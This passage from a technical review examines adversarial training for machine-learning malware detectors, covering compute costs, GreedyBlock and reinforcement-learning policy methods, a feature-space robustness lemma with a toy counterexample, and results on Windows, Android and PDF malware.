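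PGD on the pictures made the update take 3.0 to 4.5 times as long. For working programs, the attack was MalGuise, which reroutes function calls inside a program and queries the detector after each attempt, for up to six rounds of 40 attempts. Altering only the recent malware made the update take 3.2 times as long. Altering the older malware as well made it take 76.8 times as long, or 18.4 hours. Attacking the older malware took 17.66 of those hours, even with 30 parallel workers.

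Those hours correspond to at least 200 seconds of worker time per attack, if all the workers were busy. The older training set had about 3,060 malicious files, and Li, Akil and Bertino attacked them at three detection thresholds. The time per attack is of the same order of magnitude as the figures for IPR and Disp, although the attack and the detector were different.

The extra computing did little good. The MalGuise attack succeeded 13% of the time against the undefended detector, 5.1% after the training that used less computing, and 3.2% after the training that used more. The detector given the longer computation also caught far less unaltered malware.

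They also made all their altered programs in advance, against the undefended detector, and reused them for all 30 epochs. Making new ones in every epoch, as the min-max formula requires, would multiply the 17.66 hours by 30, so the monthly update would take about 22 days.

Rullo (2026) points out in *Phantomware* that checking whether an altered program still runs and does the same harm adds computation, since it typically means running the program in a sandbox. The training figures from Lucas and colleagues leave out these checks because their attacks are meant to preserve behaviour by construction.

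### Scaling up to a commercial dataset

VTFeed is small by commercial standards. As an illustration, suppose a company has 20 million training samples, about the size of the dataset published by Harang and Rudd, and makes one altered program from each at the Disp average of 487 seconds:

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 487\ \text{s} = 9.74\ \text{billion s} \approx 309\ \text{CPU-years}$$

This total covers only one epoch, which would take a system with 140 workers 2.2 years, and the malware would have changed by then. If Disp is limited to one sweep, which takes 28 seconds, the total falls to about 18 CPU-years, or 46 days for 140 workers. These illustrative figures assume that every sample can be attacked, but many real files are packed or can't be disassembled.

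Adversarial training in feature space takes a multiple of the computation of ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that multiple at roughly $k+1$ for $k$ steps of PGD. Assuming one forward and backward pass takes a millisecond per sample, which is slow for a small network, 50 steps for each of 20 million samples add one million seconds, or less than 12 days on one processor. At that speed, the 487 seconds spent on one working program is enough for 487,000 gradient steps.

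### Why faster methods for images do not help

Even a factor of $k+1$ was too much for large image datasets, and researchers have nearly eliminated it. In the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights also computes the gradient for the pixels, with almost no extra computation, so each step updates both the weights and the adversarial change to the image. The method trains on each batch several times in a row so that this change can develop over several steps, and it runs fewer epochs to compensate. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, this took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven steps of PGD. The network resisted attacks about as well as the PGD-trained one.

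Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM, the single-step attack researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, works if the step starts from a random point within the budget. An epoch then takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. Their network classified 45% of attacked CIFAR10 images correctly after six minutes of training, while earlier papers had reported ten hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD. Much of this speedup came from general techniques for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD took 69 minutes, free training took 21 and FGSM with a random start took 12.

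The fast method can fail abruptly, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on, but its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. To prevent this, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varies the step size during training according to how sharply the loss curves around each image. It can also predict a collapse from gradients that training already computes.

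All these methods save gradient computations, but they require adding the resulting change directly to the input. That works for pixels but not for a program's bytes, so Lucas and colleagues conclude in their follow-up that neither free nor fast training can be used for raw-byte detectors. Free training also reuses the change made to one batch as the starting point for the next, but an alteration that fits one program's code has no counterpart in another.

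A way around this would save little time. Guided Disp and Kreuk attacks take at most 20% longer than random ones, which do not use the detector's gradient, so eliminating the gradient computation would cut the time per example by at most a sixth. The malware results do resemble fast training in one respect, which is that training on a single sweep of Disp gave most of the protection against attacks of 200 sweeps. But a single sweep still takes 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent on analysing and rewriting the program.

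## Can the training examples be made more cheaply?

A defender doesn't strictly need training examples that work as programs, because a static detector never runs the file it scores. Lucas and colleagues therefore tried training on altered files that no longer run. Other researchers used only alterations an attacker could make, but replaced the separate search for alterations to each program with a learned policy, a rule that picks the next alteration for any program.

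### Training on files that do not run

Lucas and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the quick Kreuk attacks gave some protection against the much slower Disp attacks, so a training example may not have to match the attack exactly. Their first attempt to use this, Greedy training, altered half the files in each batch. It used gradients to overwrite bytes at random positions with the values that misled the detector most.

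Greedy training took only about 200,000 seconds, but the detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 76%, and the most effective attack still succeeded 79% of the time.

In their 2024 follow-up, Lucas and colleagues kept the idea but changed how they altered the files. Their new method, GreedyBlock training, alters a file in five steps:

1. It multiplies the file's size by the budget to get the number of bytes to overwrite, then divides them among one to five blocks. With a 1 MB file, a budget of 1% and four blocks, each block has 2,500 bytes, about five of MalConv's windows.
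2. It estimates how much each byte contributes to the detector's score, using a method called integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real file. It then picks the blocks that contribute most.
3. It fills these blocks with random bytes.
4. It moves these bytes one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss and rounds the results to real bytes, as a Kreuk attack does.
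5. It repeats the gradient step up to ten times, but stops early if the detector misclassifies the file.

Unlike a Kreuk attack, GreedyBlock training can overwrite any part of the file, including code. It doesn't have to disassemble the file or look for equivalent instructions, so it avoids the slow steps of IPR and Disp.

Grouping the bytes in blocks makes the training files more closely resemble Disp and Kreuk examples, which also contain runs of chosen bytes. Lucas and colleagues expected this to train the detector to base its decisions on larger stretches of a file, so that an attacker would have to change more of it. For the same reason, they added dropout, which sets a random share of the network's inputs or internal values to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend on a few of them.

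Two other changes protect accuracy on ordinary files. GreedyBlock training alters only one file per batch, whereas Greedy training filled half of every batch with files unlike any real program. Lucas and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and trained for up to three epochs instead of one.

Robustness in the table is one minus the success rate of the most successful attack. The Disp and Kreuk attacks may again enlarge a file by 5%. The detection rate is measured at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

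| Training | IPR success | Disp success | Kreuk success | Robustness | Detection rate | Training time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 0.01 | 96% | – |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 | 91% | 14,960,000 |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 0.21 | 76% | 200,000 |
| Best GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 0.83 | 96% | 929,000 |

The best GreedyBlock detector resists all three attacks better than the detector trained on those attacks, and it catches as much unaltered malware as the original MalConv.

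The follow-up's title refers to training in hours, but 929,000 seconds is nearly 11 days. The fastest GreedyBlock runs took roughly 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The comparison with 15 million seconds is also uneven, because Lucas and colleagues added up the computing time of all the attacks for the older detectors but measured elapsed time for GreedyBlock, using the timestamps of saved models. With the attacks spread over the group's 140 workers, the older method takes little more than a day, so it can finish sooner on a large enough cluster. GreedyBlock's practical advantage is that it needs only one server with an ordinary processor.

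### How far the GreedyBlock result reaches

The method also worked on AvastNet, another network that reads raw bytes. The best AvastNet detector had a robustness of 0.88 according to the attack results, although the accompanying text gives 0.71. Training it took 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days. The adversarially trained versions of AvastNet had a robustness of at most 0.01, but they were a weak comparison because Lucas and colleagues had trained them only on IPR or only on Disp, and Kreuk attacks defeated both almost every time.

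GreedyBlock's blocks imitate two of the three attacks in the test, Disp and Kreuk. The third, IPR, swaps instructions in place and inserts no blocks, so the drop in its success rate from 26% to 10% is the best sign that GreedyBlock's protection extends beyond the attacks it imitates. Lucas and colleagues also checked whether training on blocks had left the detector open to tiny changes. They overwrote only the one to five most influential bytes, and none of 214 attempts fooled the GreedyBlock detector. They did not repeat the earlier test with renamed or added file sections.

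An outside comparison would help, but Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) left adversarial training out of *EXE-Bench*, their benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, for two reasons. The fastest earlier method they found took 5.7 days to train for three epochs on fewer than 300,000 files, and their own training set was twice as large. They also say that the attacks used in such training are either unreleased or missing components, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. The second reason applies less to GreedyBlock, which needs no attack code during training.

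Ponte and colleagues' results raise the question of whether MalConv is worth hardening. They attacked the detectors by rewriting a header or inserting content, some of it from benign programs, and scored robustness from 0 to 1. MalConv with ordinary training scored 0.18, while the decision trees trained on EMBER's features scored 0.80 without adversarial training. The benchmark did not include attacks that rewrite code, such as IPR and Disp.

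### Finding the best of 375 detectors

The GreedyBlock detector in the table is the best of 375. Lucas and colleagues tried every combination of five budgets and five levels of each of two kinds of dropout, and saved a detector from each of the 125 runs after one, two and three epochs. Of these detectors, 129 performed poorly, catching less than 80% of the malware at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

At the group's earlier average of 1.5 million CPU-seconds per test, the months of attacks on all 375 detectors would total nearly 18 CPU-years, about 37 times the CPU time needed to make the examples for the detector trained on all three attacks. The method greatly reduced the computing needed for training, but the search for good settings used far more than the method saved. The winning detector's reported score is also biased upward, because Lucas and colleagues chose the detector by its score on the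 same 100 malicious programs.

The search only partly explains why the method works. Runs with a budget of zero, which overwrite nothing, gave detectors with low robustness, so the altered files matter. Heavy dropout on the input tended to make detectors less robust. But none of the runs scattered the bytes or altered half a batch, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Greedy training came from overwriting bytes in blocks and how much from altering a smaller share of each batch.

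To reduce the computation needed for testing, Lucas and colleagues predicted each detector's robustness from quick measurements, which they call robustness proxies. One group describes the gradients and byte contributions, for example their size, how much they differ between neighbouring bytes, and how quickly the score changes when the most important bytes are removed. This group comes from research on images, where robust networks tend to have smoother decision boundaries. The other proxies are the success rate of the fast Kreuk attack, the detection rate and the detection threshold.

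A defender first runs the full attacks on some of the detectors and fits a linear regression that predicts robustness from the proxies. The regression then ranks the remaining detectors, and the defender attacks only the most promising ones. Lucas and colleagues tried this in three ways:

| Procedure | Epochs of training | Detectors attacked | Best robustness found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack everything | 375 | 375 | 0.83 |
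| Fit on 81 detectors, attack the top tenth of the rest | 375 | 110 | 0.83 |
| First discard detectors with a detection rate below 80%, then fit on a fifth of the others | 375 | 69 | 0.83 |
| Also stop unpromising runs after one or two epochs | 219 | 50 | 0.83 |

In the first two procedures that used proxies, the correlations between predicted and measured robustness were 0.92 and 0.91. Part of this agreement arises because Kreuk success is one of the proxies and is also used to determine robustness. For Disp success, which none of the proxies measures directly, the correlations between predicted and measured values were 0.86 and 0.79.

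The predictions are more useful for removing bad detectors than for ranking good ones. Among the 12 runs that lasted all three epochs in the procedure that stopped runs early, the correlation was only 0.06. A defender would still have to attack all the finalists, and might already have discarded a better detector. Even 50 full tests would take about 75 million CPU-seconds at the earlier average, five times the attack time used to train the best adversarially trained detector. A company could skip the search by reusing the winning settings, but Lucas and colleagues did not test whether those settings work best on other data.

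### Learning a policy for altering malware

IPR and Disp search from scratch for every program. Reinforcement learning can reuse some of what it learned from earlier programs. A policy network takes a description of the current program and outputs the next alteration. After each attempt, training adjusts the network according to a reward, such as the drop in the detector's score, so that what worked on one program influences the choices for the next.

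In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) applied this approach, which they call AutoRobust, to a neural network from a well-known commercial antivirus product. The network reads sandbox reports, which list the files, registry keys, commands and library functions a program used while running. The group ran 26,200 Windows programs for 150 seconds each to produce the reports. The 17,600 malicious programs came from only three malware families, which the group selected because they show malicious behaviour without an internet connection.

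The policy can add entries to a report and replace most existing ones, but it can't delete any, since an attacker would have to rewrite the malware's source code to do that. It also can't replace the names of library functions. If it renames a file, the system changes the name throughout the report, so the report still describes a program that could exist.

Training has 15 rounds. In each round, a new policy learns to evade the current detector, and the detector then trains for one epoch on both the original and the altered reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues start a new policy each round because old ones often failed against the retrained detector. What a policy learns is therefore reused across programs within a round, but not in later rounds.

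A full session took about 45 hours. The group estimates that building and running a new program after every alteration would have taken seven years, about 1,360 times as long. But the time saved comes from editing reports instead of programs, and a conventional search could do the same. Like GreedyBlock, AutoRobust trains on examples that nobody has built as programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that only the attacker needs a real program, while the defender needs just the features such a program would have. They altered the sandbox's monitoring software to show that running malware could produce such changes to the reports, and checked a handful of cases by hand.

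With up to 1,000 changes per report, about the number of entries in an average report, a policy evaded the original detector 73.8% of the time. After AutoRobust training, the evasion rate was 0% with the same limit and 1.6% with up to 2,000 changes. Adversarial training with ordinary gradient methods barely helped, leaving the rate at about 72% for both limits. Accuracy on unaltered reports rose from 99.0% to 99.1% with either kind of training.

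Each test used a newly trained policy and reports that had not appeared in training. This is much harder than reusing the altered reports from earlier rounds, but the new policy could make only the same kinds of changes as the old ones. The comparison with gradient methods is also weak evidence for the value of a policy. Those methods ignored which entries an attacker can change, so AutoRobust may have outperformed them because its alterations were realistic, and a separate search through each report might have done as well.

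Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theorem. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 when it evades the detector and 0 when it fails, so that its average reward is its success rate. If the best possible policy averages $1-p$, the detector resists every attack that uses the same alterations with probability $p$. This is true almost by definition. It would guarantee robustness only if training had found the best possible policy, and a failed attack doesn't prove that it did. The 0% is therefore an experimental result about the policies the group trained.

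### A policy against a search through each app

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison by giving a policy and a per-app search the same alterations to choose from. They altered Android malware by adding pieces of code from benign apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues had done. For detectors that use Drebin's features, the attacker could choose among 3,143 pieces. McFadden and colleagues computed beforehand which features each piece adds, so they could train the policy on feature vectors without building any apps.

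A policy can use what it learned from one detector against others. In one test, the group trained policies against a substitute detector, then let them query the real target up to 20 times per app. The target answered only "malicious" or "benign". When it used the same features as the substitute but a different kind of model, 87.4% of the malware evaded it. Apps that the same policies had altered to fool the substitute evaded the target only 44.7% of the time when reused unchanged. Averaged over all combinations of seven detectors, three feature sets and two training periods, the policies succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the strongest per-app attack, the greedy search from Pierazzi and colleagues.

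For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues used a version of the policy that receives the detector's score after every added piece. They hardened the seven detectors over 15 rounds, again with a new policy in each round. They hardened a second set of detectors with examples from the greedy search, then attacked both sets with both methods. The table gives the average attack success rates.

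| Attack used in the test | After training on the policy's examples | After training on the greedy search's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| Greedy search | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, training on the policy's examples gave better protection than training on the greedy search's examples, even against the greedy search itself. Two neural networks, however, did slightly better against the greedy search after training on its examples. One of them still let through 47% of the greedy attacks after that training, compared with 51% after training on the policy's examples.

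McFadden and colleagues attribute the advantage to more varied examples. The greedy search always adds the pieces that help most, so it keeps choosing the same few. A policy makes many random choices while learning, and the group collected every successful example from that period, including several versions of the same app. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more examples.

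McFadden and colleagues give no training times, so we can't tell whether the policy saves computing time. They hardened 560 detectors, which suggests that hardening one doesn't take very long, at least when it doesn't require building apps. But the examples get harder to find as the detector improves. With the same amount of policy training in every round, the number of new examples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 134 in the tenth and 82 in the last. They therefore doubled the policy training every five rounds. Over 15 rounds, this takes 2.3 times as much policy training and yields 23% more examples, though the extra ones exploit weaknesses that remain after several rounds of hardening.

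### New alterations and later malware

McFadden and colleagues also tested their detectors on alterations that were missing from training. They hardened the detectors using only half the pieces of code. An attack policy restricted to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but with the full set it succeeded 91.3% of the time. Against detectors trained on the greedy search's examples, the success rate was even higher, at 96.1%. The added pieces came from benign apps and entered the malware in the same way as those used in training, so the hardened detectors had evidently learned to discount particular pieces of benign code, and an attacker can collect more of them.

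This test also matters for the other results. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reached 0%, but they permitted the same changes in training and testing. GreedyBlock may be less exposed because it chooses byte values freely instead of drawing on a fixed collection, but nobody has tested it in a comparable way.

Malware also changes over time. Even without an attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 64% of the malware from 2022 and 95% of that from 2024. Newer malware was easier to disguise, although the attack success rates count only malware that all the detectors caught before it was altered. The average success rate of the policies that could only query the target rose from 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year to 95.4% on malware from three years later.

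McFadden and colleagues measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Hardening with the policy's examples lowered the average score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. Over three years, it raised the average from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the altered apps made the training data more varied. Both three-year scores are far too low for practical use.

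Detectors need regular retraining to keep up, and this can undo the hardening. The group retrained the detectors every month on 400 recent apps, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. In one version, they also trained a policy on the new malware each month and added its examples:

| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrained | 26.7 | 99.9% |
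| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened once, then monthly retraining with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly retraining with new adversarial examples kept nearly all the benefit of both methods. However, the attacker in this table used policies trained at the start and never updated. Detectors hardened in the same way let through 9.9% of the malware when the attacker trained a new policy against them, compared with 0.1% here. An attacker who retrained as often as the defender would probably get much more than 0.6% of the malware through.

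## Does robustness to feature-space attacks carry over to working malware?

A defender could avoid nearly all of the computing described so far if training on altered feature vectors also protected a detector against altered programs. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers a valid proof that it does, but the proof depends on a condition that ordinary feature-space training does not meet.

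### The subset argument

Any altered program that evades the detector has a feature vector that the detector misclassifies. If a defender trains the detector until it no longer misclassifies any vectors, the defender doesn't need to know which vectors correspond to actual programs.

Doan and colleagues state this as a lemma. In the notation used earlier, $z$ is the malware, $x=\varphi(z)$ is its feature vector, $\Gamma$ stands for the constraints on real alterations, and $\Omega$ is the set of allowed changes to the vector. Let $p(x)$ be the detector's probability of malware, with an alarm at 0.5 or above. Lemma 1 is then

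$$\exists\,T:\; T(z)\models\Gamma,\;\; p(\varphi(T(z)))<0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists\,\delta\in\Omega:\; p(x+\delta)<0.5$$

In words, if some working alteration of the malware evades the detector, then some allowed change to its feature vector does too.

The natural choice for $\delta$ is the change that the real alteration caused, $\varphi(T(z))-x$. Adding it to $x$ gives the altered program's vector, and therefore the same score, so it remains to show that $\delta$ belongs to $\Omega$. The lemma gets this from a theorem that Pierazzi and colleagues prove by contradiction. Suppose that no change in $\Omega$ evades the detector but that some sequence of program alterations does. Each alteration shifts the vector, and the shifts add up to one total change that evades the detector. The constraints on real programs are at least as strict as those on vectors, so this change must be in $\Omega$,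 which contradicts the assumption.

Two corollaries follow. Write $A_\Gamma$ for the vectors of all working programs that evade the detector, and $A_\Omega$ for all the evading vectors that $\Omega$ allows:

$$\text{Corollary 1: } A_\Gamma\subseteq A_\Omega \qquad\qquad \text{Corollary 2: } A_\Omega=\varnothing\;\Rightarrow\; A_\Gamma=\varnothing$$

Under the first corollary, real adversarial examples are a subset of feature-space ones. Under the second, a detector that resists every feature-space attack also resists every real one. Doan and colleagues point out that the reverse is false, because a detector that resists every real attack may still misclassify vectors that no attacker can turn into working malware.

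### Two conditions

The proof needs $\Omega$ to contain every change that a real attack can cause:

$$\{\varphi(T(z))-\varphi(z)\;:\;T(z)\models\Gamma\}\;\subseteq\;\Omega$$

Pierazzi and colleagues satisfy this coverage condition by definition, because they derive $\Omega$ from $\Gamma$. But PGD needs a specific set to project onto, and Doan and colleagues train on a different one, in which no feature may change by more than a fixed budget $\varepsilon$:

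$$B_\varepsilon=\{\delta:\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The lemma holds for $\Omega$, but the training uses the ball $B_\varepsilon$, whose radius $\varepsilon$ is not based on what attackers can do.

Small perturbation balls come from image research, where they keep the altered picture looking like the original. Modified malware does not need to resemble the original file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that an attacker can change almost any static feature by bloating the program, for instance with useless sections.

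Padding a file can change a feature by more than 0.3, the largest budget that Doan and colleagues tested. In a 100,000-byte file in which all byte values are equally common, each value has a frequency of 0.004. Appending 100,000 copies of one value raises its frequency to 0.502, a change of about 0.5 unless the detector rescales its features. Their hardened detectors still caught most of the malware padded with 100,000 identical bytes, but Corollary 2 can't explain why.

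Corollary 2 also requires the detector to be robust on the whole of $\Omega$, and real detectors aren't. Doan and colleagues used PGD to attack an ordinary, non-Bayesian network that had been adversarially trained on Harang and Rudd's data. It caught 95.4% of unaltered malware, 89.9% at an attack budget of 0.05, 47.7% at 0.1 and only 13.3% at 0.3. Their Bayesian detector did better but caught only 23.1% at the largest budget. A detector may therefore fail on a ball wide enough to cover real attacks.

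A weaker guarantee would still be useful. If coverage held, the share of malware that real attacks could get past the detector would be no higher than the share with an evading vector somewhere in $\Omega$. But PGD may miss some of those vectors, so its success rate can be lower than that upper bound, and a real attack may succeed more often than PGD.

### A counterexample with two features

Suppose a toy detector measures the share of a file's bytes that are encrypted, $x_1$, and the share that are readable text, $x_2$. It flags the file if $2x_1-x_2-0.5$ is positive. A 400 KB malicious file contains 320 KB of encrypted data and 40 KB of text, so its features are (0.80, 0.10). A benign file has features (0.20, 0.50). Training uses a ball of radius $\varepsilon=0.10$, and the attacker can only append text.

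| Vector | Encrypted | Text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original malware | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Worst point in the malware's ball | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Malware with 50 KB of text appended | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Malware with 300 KB of text appended | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Malware with 600 KB of text appended | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| Benign file | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Worst point in the benign file's ball | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

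The detector makes no mistakes inside either ball, so adversarial training has nothing left to correct. Padding of up to 50 KB keeps the malware inside its ball. Once the attacker appends about 267 KB, the file evades the detector with its malicious code unchanged. Lemma 1 still holds, because the padded file corresponds to a feature-space attack, a change of (−0.48, +0.54), but that change lies outside the ball.

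### Why a larger ball is not the answer

Covering 600 KB of padding would require a perturbation budget of 0.54, and the attacker can always append more. At a budget of 0.60, the perturbation ball around the malware includes the benign file, so no detector can label everything in the ball as malware and still classify the benign file correctly.

False alarms start well before that. Suppose a benign installer has features (0.58, 0.05) because its compressed contents look encrypted. With a budget of 0.10, a detector can still tell it from the malware, for example by flagging only files that are more than 65% encrypted. With a budget of 0.25, the installer lies inside the malware's ball, so a detector that is robust on the whole ball has to flag it. But the attacker could never have given the malware these features, because appending text only raises the text share, which started at 0.10. Flagging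 the installer therefore gives no protection, and the larger ball still doesn't cover 600 KB of padding.

Other vectors in the ball belong to no file. If no byte counts as both encrypted and text, the two shares can't add up to more than 1. This rules out an eighth of the malware's original ball, including the corner (0.90, 0.20). Flagging an impossible vector causes no false alarm by itself, because no benign file has that vector. But a model has limited capacity, so fitting its boundary around impossible vectors can make it less accurate on possible ones.

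A detector can also fail the feature-space test and still be immune to the real attacker. For example, suppose a detector ignores text and flags a file if more than 75% of the remaining bytes are encrypted. For the malware this figure is 320 out of 360 KB, or 89%, however much text the attacker appends. The installer (61%) and the other benign file (40%) are not flagged. But the malware's ball also contains the vector (0.70, 0.00), which this detector classifies as benign. Adversarial training on the ball would therefore penalise the detector for an attack that cannot happen.

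### A direct comparison in three domains

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gap matters in practice in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They hardened one copy of a model on examples from a fast attack that ignores realism, and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then attacked both copies with realistic attacks and measured robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples a model still classifies correctly.

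For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. "Poorly executed comedy" becomes "pKorly executed comedy" when misspelled and "faintly executed comedy" when a synonym is used. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack is PGD. The realistic one is FENCE, which follows the gradient but keeps related features consistent. For instance, if it changes the number of packets, it must also change the number of bytes.

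For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED. It makes ten changes to a file, runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to combine and improve the variants that do best. Generating one example takes 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

| Task | Unhardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
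| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Hardening on unrealistic examples worked as well as hardening on realistic ones for botnets, gave partial protection for text and did almost nothing for malware. The gain for malware was about half a percentage point, or roughly six of 1,069 files. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. After hardening on AIMED's examples, accuracy on unaltered files rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

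Unrealistic examples alone don't explain the malware result. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a slower feature-space search that respects known relations between features, such as that a file can't import more of the listed functions than its total number of imports. All of MoEvA2's examples passed checks of these relations, while none of PGD's did. Yet hardening on MoEvA2's examples left robust accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the unhardened model. In the botnet test, PGD's examples failed every check, but hardening on them still gave complete protection.

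Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the directions in which the attacks move the feature vectors. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the fast and realistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks mainly changed the same feature, a count of bytes sent from one network port. PGD on malware changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, while AIMED changed only 350 of them in more than half of its examples.

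They measured distance relative to the nearest benign file that the model classified correctly. On average, PGD moved malware 0.02 times that distance and AIMED moved it 42 times. This is the coverage problem again, because the training examples stay close to the original malware while the real attack moves far from it. But the average of 42 may not be typical. The results list a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2 and zero for AIMED. The first is impossible for distances that average 0.02, so the two entries may have been swapped. If they were, a few files with enormous changes account for most of AIMED's average.

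The experiment doesn't refute Corollary 2, because nobody showed that the hardened detector resisted feature-space attacks. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient for PGD to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore made the PGD examples against a neural network with the same AUC. They also retrained the forest only once on a fixed batch, the procedure that had worked poorly for Grosse and colleagues in 2016. The 95.2% figure measures resistance only to the same attack that supplied the training examples.

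Dyrmishi and colleagues go too far in concluding that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, no amount of computing will make them help. They tried four times as many examples, but all of these stayed close to the original files, so the experiment couldn't test whether more distant examples would help. Raising PGD's budget above 0.1 did not move the most distant examples any farther, presumably because the search stopped once it had fooled the network.

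### Malicious PDF files

In an earlier experiment, Tong, Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained detectors of malicious PDF files, with new attacks against each updated version (*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, 2017). The attack on real files, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and uses a sandbox to check that the malicious behaviour survives. The feature-space attack changes one feature at a time to make the feature vector look as benign as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

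The table shows the share of 100 malicious PDF files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector. SL2013 and Hidost use yes-or-no features that describe how the parts of a PDF are connected. PDFRate uses numbers such as file size and counts of certain keywords.

| Detector | Features | Before hardening | After feature-space hardening | After hardening on EvadeML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
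| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 135 | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Feature-space hardening helped much more here than in the malware test by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and repeated retraining and longer steps may both have contributed to the difference. For the two structural detectors, though, it still fell well short of training on real files. The choice of features also mattered. When Tong and colleagues reduced PDFRate's numeric features to yes-or-no values, EvadeML failed every time, even without hardening.

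The protection reduced accuracy, mostly at the low false-alarm rates that users need. Hidost's AUC stayed above 99% after feature-space hardening, but its detection rate fell markedly at false-alarm rates below 1%. PDFRate had the same problem below about 1.5%. For SL2013, Tong and colleagues also tried a smaller penalty on distance, which lets the feature-space attack make larger changes to the features. The detector became slightly more robust but substantially less accurate on ordinary files.

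Part of that drawback came from training the detectors against attacks that can't work. The feature-space attack could delete features that a malicious PDF needs, such as the one indicating that a script runs when the file opens. When Tong and colleagues prohibited changes to a handful of such features, the detectors became more accurate on ordinary files, and robustness to EvadeML rose to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost. Excluding some impossible feature vectors could improve robustness to real files only because the detectors weren't already fully robust to the larger set of attacks.

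### Attacks that were not in the training data

Training on working files also leaves gaps in coverage, because one attack produces only some of the files that attackers could make. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the hardened detectors against other attacks. One imitates the files that the detector scores as most clearly benign, and it evaded the EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate in most cases. Another disguises keywords so that the feature extractor does not detect them, and it cut that version's robustness to about 30%. The version hardened in feature space withstood both attacks.

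The structural detectors showed a similar contrast under an attack that only adds features. They caught almost none of the altered malware after training on EvadeML, but all of it after feature-space training with the necessary features held fixed. This is weaker evidence about working malware because nobody built the altered files, although adding the corresponding parts to a PDF should be feasible.

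These results are the best support for the practical side of Doan and colleagues' argument. Because a feature-space attack isn't limited to the alterations one attack program uses, training against it can prepare a detector for real attacks its developers never tried. GreedyBlock training used files that don't run, yet it also protected against attacks on working programs.

More recent malware results are less encouraging. Gradient-based training barely helped the commercial detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that training their monthly retrained detector on either PGD or MalGuise gave it no protection against the other.

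*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that tests the robustness of Android malware detectors in two tracks. In the first, the attack changes Drebin feature vectors directly. In the second, defenders choose their own features and the attack alters the apps themselves. In both tracks, a detector must flag no more than 1% of benign apps before the organisers measure its robustness. The attack can change at most 100 features in either track, but attackers outside the competition don't face this limit.

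## How can feature-space training be fitted to what attackers can do?

A uniform ball fits real attackers badly because it leaves out large changes that are easy to make, such as heavy padding, and includes small ones that would break the malware. Several groups have kept the speed of feature-space training but replaced the ball with a set of changes that comes closer to meeting the coverage condition. (Bayesian training keeps the ball and changes the model instead.) Other groups have redesigned the features or the classifier so that some kinds of attack cannot work.

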